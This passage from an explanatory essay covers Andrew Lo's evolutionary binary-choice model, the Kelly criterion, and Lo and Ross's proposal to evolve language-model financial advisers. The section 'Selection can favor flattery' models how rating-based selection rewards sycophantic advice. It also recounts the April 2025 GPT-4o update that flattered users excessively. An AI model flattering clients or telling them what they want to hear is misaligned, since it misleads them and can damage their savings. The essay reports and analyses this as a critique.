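The numerical prediction also depends on treating the game as a participant's only source of offspring, which Lo and colleagues call an extreme simplification. If participants had as little as 7.5 cents of other income per guess, and it counted toward offspring in the same way, the best strategy for everyone in the model would be to choose the more likely picture every time. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the difference much better than it supports the theory behind it.

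What participants wrote afterwards suggests another explanation. The sequence was random, but 44% said they had found a pattern in it. These people randomized more, as did those who had taken a class in probability or statistics. The difference between the payment schemes appeared only among the three-quarters who reported using a strategy, although the remaining group was too small to reveal much. Deliberate attempts to beat the game do not fit well with a model of mindless inherited behavior.

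Other research points to deliberate choice. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that most people who mix their choices do so consciously and can give coherent reasons, even though mixing lowers their expected earnings when one option is plainly worse. The experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* link matching to expectations about a whole sequence. Someone who expects seven heads in ten tosses may try to produce a list of guesses with seven heads, instead of treating each toss as a separate bet.

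People can also learn to stop matching. David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy reported in 2002 that large proportions of their participants learned to choose the better option consistently when given substantial payments, regular feedback and long practice. In 2022, Carmen Saldana and colleagues reported that Guinea baboons maximized in prediction tasks, while people matched only in the simplest ones. If matching were an ancient default that primates share, baboons should match at least as readily as people do.

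### Herrnstein's law is something else

Brennan and Lo treat probability matching as another name for "Herrnstein's Law", as does the paper reporting the 2021 experiment. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied pigeons pecking at two keys. Under his matching law, the share of an animal's pecks that go to a key equals the share of its rewards that come from that key. In probability matching, the share of choices instead matches how often each outcome occurs, whether or not the animal collects a reward.

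In the 70/30 guessing game, probability matching and Herrnstein's law conflict. A probability matcher guesses the likelier picture 70% of the time but earns 84% of their rewards from those guesses (0.49 out of 0.58), which violates the law. Someone who always guesses the likelier picture obeys it, because all their guesses and all their rewards come from that picture.

Herrnstein's pigeons also had a good reason to switch between keys. Rewards became available after varying intervals and stayed available until the next peck, so a key was more likely to produce a reward if the pigeon hadn't pecked it for a while. The odds of a coin toss, by contrast, don't depend on earlier guesses. Evidence for Herrnstein's law is therefore not evidence that animals match probabilities, and the two need different explanations.

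### From offspring to wealth

The book's main mathematical link between biology and investing is that wealth multiplies over time much as a lineage does. *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2017) replaces numbers of offspring with investment returns and lets f stand for the share of wealth that an investor puts into asset a. The formula for f* then becomes the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

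In their example, a risky asset doubles or halves in each period with equal probability, and cash keeps its value. Under the Kelly criterion, an investor puts half of their wealth into the risky asset and restores that split every period. The table shows what one dollar becomes after 20 periods.

| Share in the risky asset | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
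| 25% | $3.36 | $2.45 |
| 50% (Kelly) | $10.55 | $3.25 |
| 100% | $86.74 | $1.00 |

The Kelly investor has about a 75% chance of finishing ahead of someone who puts everything into the risky asset, and this chance approaches 100% as the number of periods grows. The higher average in the bottom row comes from a few enormous wins.

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this mathematics but denied that it determines how people should invest. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), he grants that over a long enough period the Kelly investor will almost certainly beat someone who follows Samuelson's own tastes for risk, but he sees no reason to give up those tastes. Someone who cares only about average wealth should choose the bottom row of the table, and a very cautious person may prefer the second. The Kelly criterion is exactly right for people with logarithmic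 utility, who value every doubling of their wealth equally.

Zhang and colleagues cite Samuelson and agree that long-run growth is a much more compelling goal for a population than for an investor. They ask which investors will end up with the money rather than what investors should want. Lo and colleagues show that when two investors keep to fixed strategies, the one whose wealth has the higher long-run growth rate eventually owns almost all of their combined wealth, whatever either of them wanted. This is compatible with Samuelson's objection, since a person can knowingly choose a strategy that will probably leave them with a small share of the total.

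Selection of this kind can be very slow. In the example, an investor who holds 40% in the risky asset falls behind the Kelly investor, who holds 50%, by only about 0.2% per period. At that rate, the ratio between their fortunes takes more than 300 periods to double. Real investors change strategy, spend money and die long before that, and fund managers also gain or lose money when clients invest or withdraw.

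When two investors compete, the Kelly criterion isn't always best for one who wants the largest expected share of their total wealth at a fixed date. It is best if the other investor follows it. But if the other investor takes slightly more risk than Kelly recommends, the first should also take more than Kelly recommends if richer, and less if poorer. This is because the richer investor can protect a lead by imitating the poorer one, who has to invest differently to catch up.

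These results assume that trading has no effect on returns. In a real market, a strategy that attracts a lot of money pushes up the prices of the assets it buys. *Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach* (2020) studies a market game with a counterpart to the Kelly rule. An investor who follows that rule survives, meaning that competitors cannot drive the investor's share of wealth toward zero.

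### What the model implies about markets

The binary-choice model can show which fixed behaviors multiply and, when returns are set outside the model, which investors accumulate wealth. Because it has no buyers, sellers or prices, it cannot show whether prices reflect available information or when they will stop doing so, which is what the central claims of the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis are about.

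The book relies on other material for those claims. It uses a separate computational model to examine how trading strategies with long memories can profit from those with short ones. Other chapters report measurements of traders' emotional responses, analyze hedge fund returns, and use stock transactions to reconstruct the sudden losses of quantitative funds in August 2007. The chapters on culture and regulation rely mostly on history and analogy, and include a proposal for a Capital Markets Safety Board.

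Such evidence can show that markets change and that traders are emotional, but a reader could accept all of it and still reject the evolutionary model. The hypothesis is also hard to refute in its general form, because it allows for both efficient and inefficient periods. A sharper test would be to predict when a market will become less efficient. The mutation model comes closest to allowing such a test, since it links the rate of new entry to how often conditions change, and researchers could measure both across industries.

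## Lo's use of the model for large language models

In 2024, Lo proposed applying the binary-choice model to artificial intelligence. In *Generative AI from Theory to Practice* (2024), Lo and Jillian Ross, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, ask what a large language model would need before it could give financial advice without a disclaimer. Large language models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language.

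Human financial advisers can have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Lo and Ross think a language model can play an adviser convincingly but lacks the sense of responsibility that the law expects. They offer several ideas for closing this gap, which they call a road map rather than a solution. The evolutionary idea takes up only a few paragraphs and includes no algorithm or experiment.

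### Advice without empathy

Clients often need emotional support when markets fall so that they don't panic and sell. Lo and Ross call language models "inherently sociopathic" because, as far as anyone could tell in 2024, the models imitated emotion statistically without building a deep internal model of what people feel. They think this explains why a language model can argue either side of a question so glibly. A language model could also deliver good and bad advice in the same pleasant tone.

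Later research on the internal workings of language models casts doubt on part of this. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), traced how several models infer a person's emotion from a description of events. They could change the inferred emotion by altering the models' internal representation of the situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found internal patterns for many emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's behavior, including how much it flattered users. The researchers stress that this does not imply the model feels anything.

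Language models therefore represent emotions internally, and those representations affect what they write. But representing a client's fear is different from caring about the client, since a con artist may also read fear very accurately. Lo and Ross's concern makes more sense if it is about how a model uses its knowledge of a client's feelings, rather than whether it has that knowledge.

### Evolution at the speed of computation

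Lo and Ross suggest subjecting language models to "evolution at the speed of computation" by treating each version as an individual in the binary-choice model. Versions that behave well would leave more successors, so their behavior would spread over many generations.

The phrase adapts one from Lo's 2017 book, *Adaptive Markets*, which describes human thought as "evolution at the speed of thought". People can imagine several plans, work out how each would turn out, and keep the best, so they can discard a bad plan without dying from it. Lo and Ross believe language models lack this kind of selection. They also point out that a chain of binary choices forms a branching tree, which they compare to a sequence of neurons. The comparison is loose, because each branch of such a tree grows from a single earlier branch, while a neuron combines signals from many others.

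Their main illustration is the career of a human adviser. Trainees receive feedback from mentors and clients, and either become successful professionals or leave the industry. Only the departures resemble selection in the binary-choice model. Trainees who improve are learning, and individuals in the model never learn.

There is a larger gap between the proposal and the problem it is meant to solve. Lo and Ross list the traits that Lo and his co-authors have derived from the model: risk aversion, loss aversion, bias and discrimination, bounded rationality, and intelligence. Empathy and duty are not on the list, and they could hardly emerge from the basic model, because nobody's choice in it affects anybody else. Since the evolutionary process can also produce discrimination, it is not an obvious way to make an adviser fair.

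### Utility functions, humility and old lawsuits

The paper's other proposals are easier to connect to financial advice. One is to give language models utility functions, economists' formulas for how much someone values different outcomes. Lo and Ross want these to reflect feelings such as compassion, envy and regret, and suggest building specialized structures for empathy into the models. This reverses the logic of the binary-choice model, which starts with no preferences. A developer could still combine the two ideas by using the utility function to decide which versions of a language model survive.

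Another proposal is humility: a model should recognize the limits of its knowledge and defer to human judgment when a question is ethically unclear. Whether selection would favor this depends on how answers are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model does best by answering only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses no points, it does best by always guessing.

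Lo and Ross also describe securities law as a "fossil record" of the ways dishonest people have exploited investors. It includes seven acts of Congress passed between 1933 and 2010, along with regulations and decades of court cases. A language model could study this record much as a securities lawyer does, but faster. Lo and Ross acknowledge that the same knowledge could help someone evade the rules, for instance by designing a tax plan with less than a 1% chance of an audit. The record is incomplete because it contains only misconduct that somebody noticed.

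Lo's group has at least begun testing this idea. In *Can generative AI provide trusted financial advice?*, Vereckey reports on a 2024 talk in which Lo described giving language models access to a collection of financial lawsuits. With this help, ChatGPT 4.0 was "relatively fair", according to Lo, while other models showed biases. This method lets models look things up but involves no selection among versions.

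### Measuring the models' biases

The group studied utility functions in more detail in *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), which had nine language models play games that economists use to measure people's preferences. The models first had to pass a test of whether they could follow each game. Six passed for dividing money with another player, three for choosing between money now and money later, and only two, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for gambling.

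When dividing money, the models were generally more generous than people and more willing to accept a poor offer. In the gambles, both GPT-4 models were less cautious than people about gains. When facing losses, GPT-4 Turbo tended to gamble, as people do, while GPT-4 tended to avoid risk.

The result that matters most for retirement advice is that all three models that passed the test discounted delayed money more steeply than people do. Ross and colleagues assumed that x dollars received after a delay d are worth x/(1 + kd) today, where a higher k means less patience. For example, $1,000 due in ten years is worth about $455 now if k is 0.01 a month, but only about $143 if k is 0.05.

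Telling GPT-4 to be more or less averse to risk or loss had small or unexpected effects on these tendencies. Showing it one worked example made it more cautious, but showing it two confused it. When the researchers asked it to advise people of different ages, it suggested that senior citizens be less averse to losses than teenagers, which is odd because older people have less time to recover from a loss.

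Ross and colleagues could not rule out that the models were repeating published experiments from their training text. Newer models have also replaced all nine, so the specific numbers are weak evidence about current systems. Other research is mixed. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes a study in which GPT's choices often fit utility maximization better than people's did. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), another survey, reports that nudges, or small changes in how options are presented, sway language models more than they sway people.

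### What would count as offspring?

The evolutionary proposal does not specify what most of the model's terms would mean for an AI adviser. The table gives one plausible reading.

| Binary-choice model | AI financial adviser | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One version of a language model | It advises many clients instead of choosing once |
| Choice of a or b | A piece of advice, such as "hold" or "sell" | Most advice has more than two options |
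| Inherited probability f | The version's tendency to give that advice | The tendency changes with the client and the wording |
| Offspring | Copies or modified successors | The developer decides how many to make |
| Fitness | Ratings, fees, returns or legal compliance | Each measure may favor a different version |

The last two rows matter most. A company chooses what counts as success for an AI adviser, whereas in nature success means leaving offspring, and nobody chooses that. The company's interests may conflict with the client's. Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, notes that a brokerage firm could instruct a model to favor products that earn commissions. If commissions determined which versions of the model survived, selection would produce the same bias without any instruction.

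Investment returns are a very slow measure of the quality of financial advice. Suppose good advice adds 1 percentage point a year to a client's return, while luck typically moves the return by 10 points. It would take about 400 years of results to tell the advice from luck with the usual statistical confidence. Adding more clients helps little if they all invest in the same markets and share the same luck. Computers can produce new versions quickly, but slow feedback limits how fast those versions can evolve.

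It would be quicker for a developer to check the advice itself, for example by measuring whether clients hold diversified portfolios or whether a version discloses its uncertainty. Selection would then favor whatever the developer already believes to be good advice, which would make the process less like natural selection and more like ordinary training.

### How developers already use selection

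Training already includes something close to what Lo and Ross propose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer. ChatGPT went through such training before its release in 2022, so language models already had feedback in 2024.

The mathematics also resembles selection. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities total 100%. If one kind of answer has a factor of 7 and all others have a factor of 1, its share rises from 10% to 44%. A lineage that leaves seven times as many offspring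 as its rivals gains the same share in one generation. Here, though, the competition is between possible answers within one model, and no version of the model has to be eliminated.

Other methods do use populations. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues made about 30 slightly altered copies of a language model in each round and scored them on a task. They then moved the original model toward the alterations that scored well. They used the copies only to determine how to adjust the original, so no lineage outgrew another.

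*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), by Abrantes, Lange and Tang, describes a method closer to biology. It combines pairs of parent models and keeps the more successful offspring. Models that solve the same problem split the reward for it, so a model gains more from solving problems that few others can. This preserves variety, which the basic binary-choice model does only when risk is shared. These papers show that developers can evolve language models when they have a clear score, but not how to score loyalty to a client.

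### Selection can favor flattery

An adviser can get good ratings by telling clients what they want to hear. Suppose each client privately prefers to hold or to sell, with equal probability, and keeps using an adviser only if its advice matches that preference. The client's preference is best for them 70% of the time. An honest adviser then keeps 70% of its clients, while a flatterer keeps them all and gives bad advice to 30% of them.

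If the number of copies of each version depends on how many clients it keeps, the ratio of flatterers to honest advisers grows by a factor of 1.43 per generation. After ten generations, the flatterer has about 35 times as many copies. The 2012 paper measures intelligence by how closely choices track the action that yields more offspring. On that measure, the flatterer scores a perfect 1 and the honest adviser scores 0.4.

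Lo and Ross do not draw this conclusion, although they warn that language models may become too persuasive. The conclusion also conflicts with Lo's advice about tone. In his 2024 talk, he said that an adviser should take the opposite tone when a client is wildly optimistic or pessimistic. A client on a buying spree might well rate such an adviser poorly.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the reward that had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI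 released the update, partly because users in small trials seemed to like it. Complaints from the wider public soon ended the update, but a client with a bad retirement plan may not discover the problem for decades.

Language models do not inevitably flatter their users. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied investors on a US platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant increased their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return they lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified investors. These changes are evidence against a possibility Baldinger considered, that flattering answers would merely confirm what investors already believed.

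### One adviser for millions of clients

Lo and Ross warn that badly trained language models could mislead investors and threaten the financial system, but they don't apply the evolutionary model's distinction between shared and separate luck. The distinction matters if millions of people use the same adviser, because its mistakes will affect all of them at once.

For example, suppose an adviser's calls on when to buy and sell are right 80% of the time. A right call multiplies a client's wealth by 1.3 and a wrong one by 0.6. If clients use many advisers whose mistakes are independent, about 80% of clients gain in each period, and their combined wealth grows about 19-fold over 20 periods. If they all use one adviser that makes 16 right calls and 4 wrong ones, their combined wealth grows only 8.6-fold. Every client loses 40% in each of the four bad periods.

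Each client faces the same odds in both cases. An adviser could therefore be loyal to each client and still create a risk for all of them together, which fiduciary duty alone would not prevent. The danger is greater in a real market, because millions of people selling at once would push prices down and hurt the clients.

But identical advice is not always dangerous. In the 2011 model, selection favors varied behavior partly because individuals can't divide their choice, whereas an investor can spread money across many assets. An AI adviser that persuades everyone to diversify, as the assistant in Baldinger's study seems to have done to some extent, may lower risk. Identical advice is most dangerous when it concerns timing or particular stocks. Using several AI systems to check one another, as Lo now recommends, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

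### How Lo's views have changed

Around 2019, Lo was arguing that financial software needed "artificial stupidity". According to the Brower Center's *Theoretically Speaking Series — Artificial Stupidity*, an announcement of one of his talks, nobody had yet found a way to capture in algorithms how people actually behave, as opposed to how they should. Software that modelled investors' mistakes might be able to prevent them. Finadium's *Bloomberg*, a summary of another talk on the subject, mentions the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis but not the binary-choice model.

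By 2024, Lo wanted the software itself to have human qualities. He and Ross thought that language models could already give "mediocre—but acceptable" advice, and that matching the best human advisers would require "some notion of selection, evolution, and fitness" in the models' training. Theirs is the only statement described here that uses the binary-choice model.

Lo's forecast became more specific in July 2025. In InvestmentNews' *MIT's Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025), he predicted that language models would be technically able to make real investment decisions for clients within five years. According to the article, which does not mention evolution, he imagined a model that could learn from feedback and, with the right regulation, take on fiduciary responsibility.

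Lo also came to think better of the models' manner. Vereckey reports in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* that in 2022 Lo asked ChatGPT what to do after losing more than a quarter of his savings, and received reasonable advice in a neutral tone. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, began by sympathizing, and Lo said that the results "blew me away". This is evidence against the 2024 suggestion that the models needed a new evolutionary process, at least to sound empathetic. Lo does not say that GPT-5.2 has the inner model of emotion that he and Ross had found lacking.

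Lo's warnings in 2026 are mostly about responsibility. In April he told CNBC that AI clearly has the financial expertise but no fiduciary duty, according to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*. In June he told Woods that letting AI agents make independent investments "would be a bad mistake at this time", though he expects it to happen eventually. He also complained that language models sound authoritative even when they are wrong. In an interview with Harvard Griffin GSAS, *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, he called it dangerous that people will soon feel able to trust these models.

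Woods reports that Lo still plans to train an adviser on the legal "fossil record" and to add modules for empathy, humility and fairness, but her article does not mention selection among versions. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) reprints the abstract of a newer paper by Lo and Ross. The abstract proposes ethical frameworks, compliance modules and working with regulators on the rules, but it does not mention selection among versions either.

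The evolutionary model offers one answer to Lo's concern that AI systems can't suffer for their mistakes, which is that selection doesn't require suffering. If a developer withdraws every version that betrays a client, disloyal behavior will become rarer whether or not a language model can fear punishment. But the developer needs a reason to withdraw them, and its current contracts with customers may not provide one. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, finds that companies offering AI services to consumers generally do not agree to act as fiduciaries, and that their terms more often make the user bear the risk of relying on the answers.
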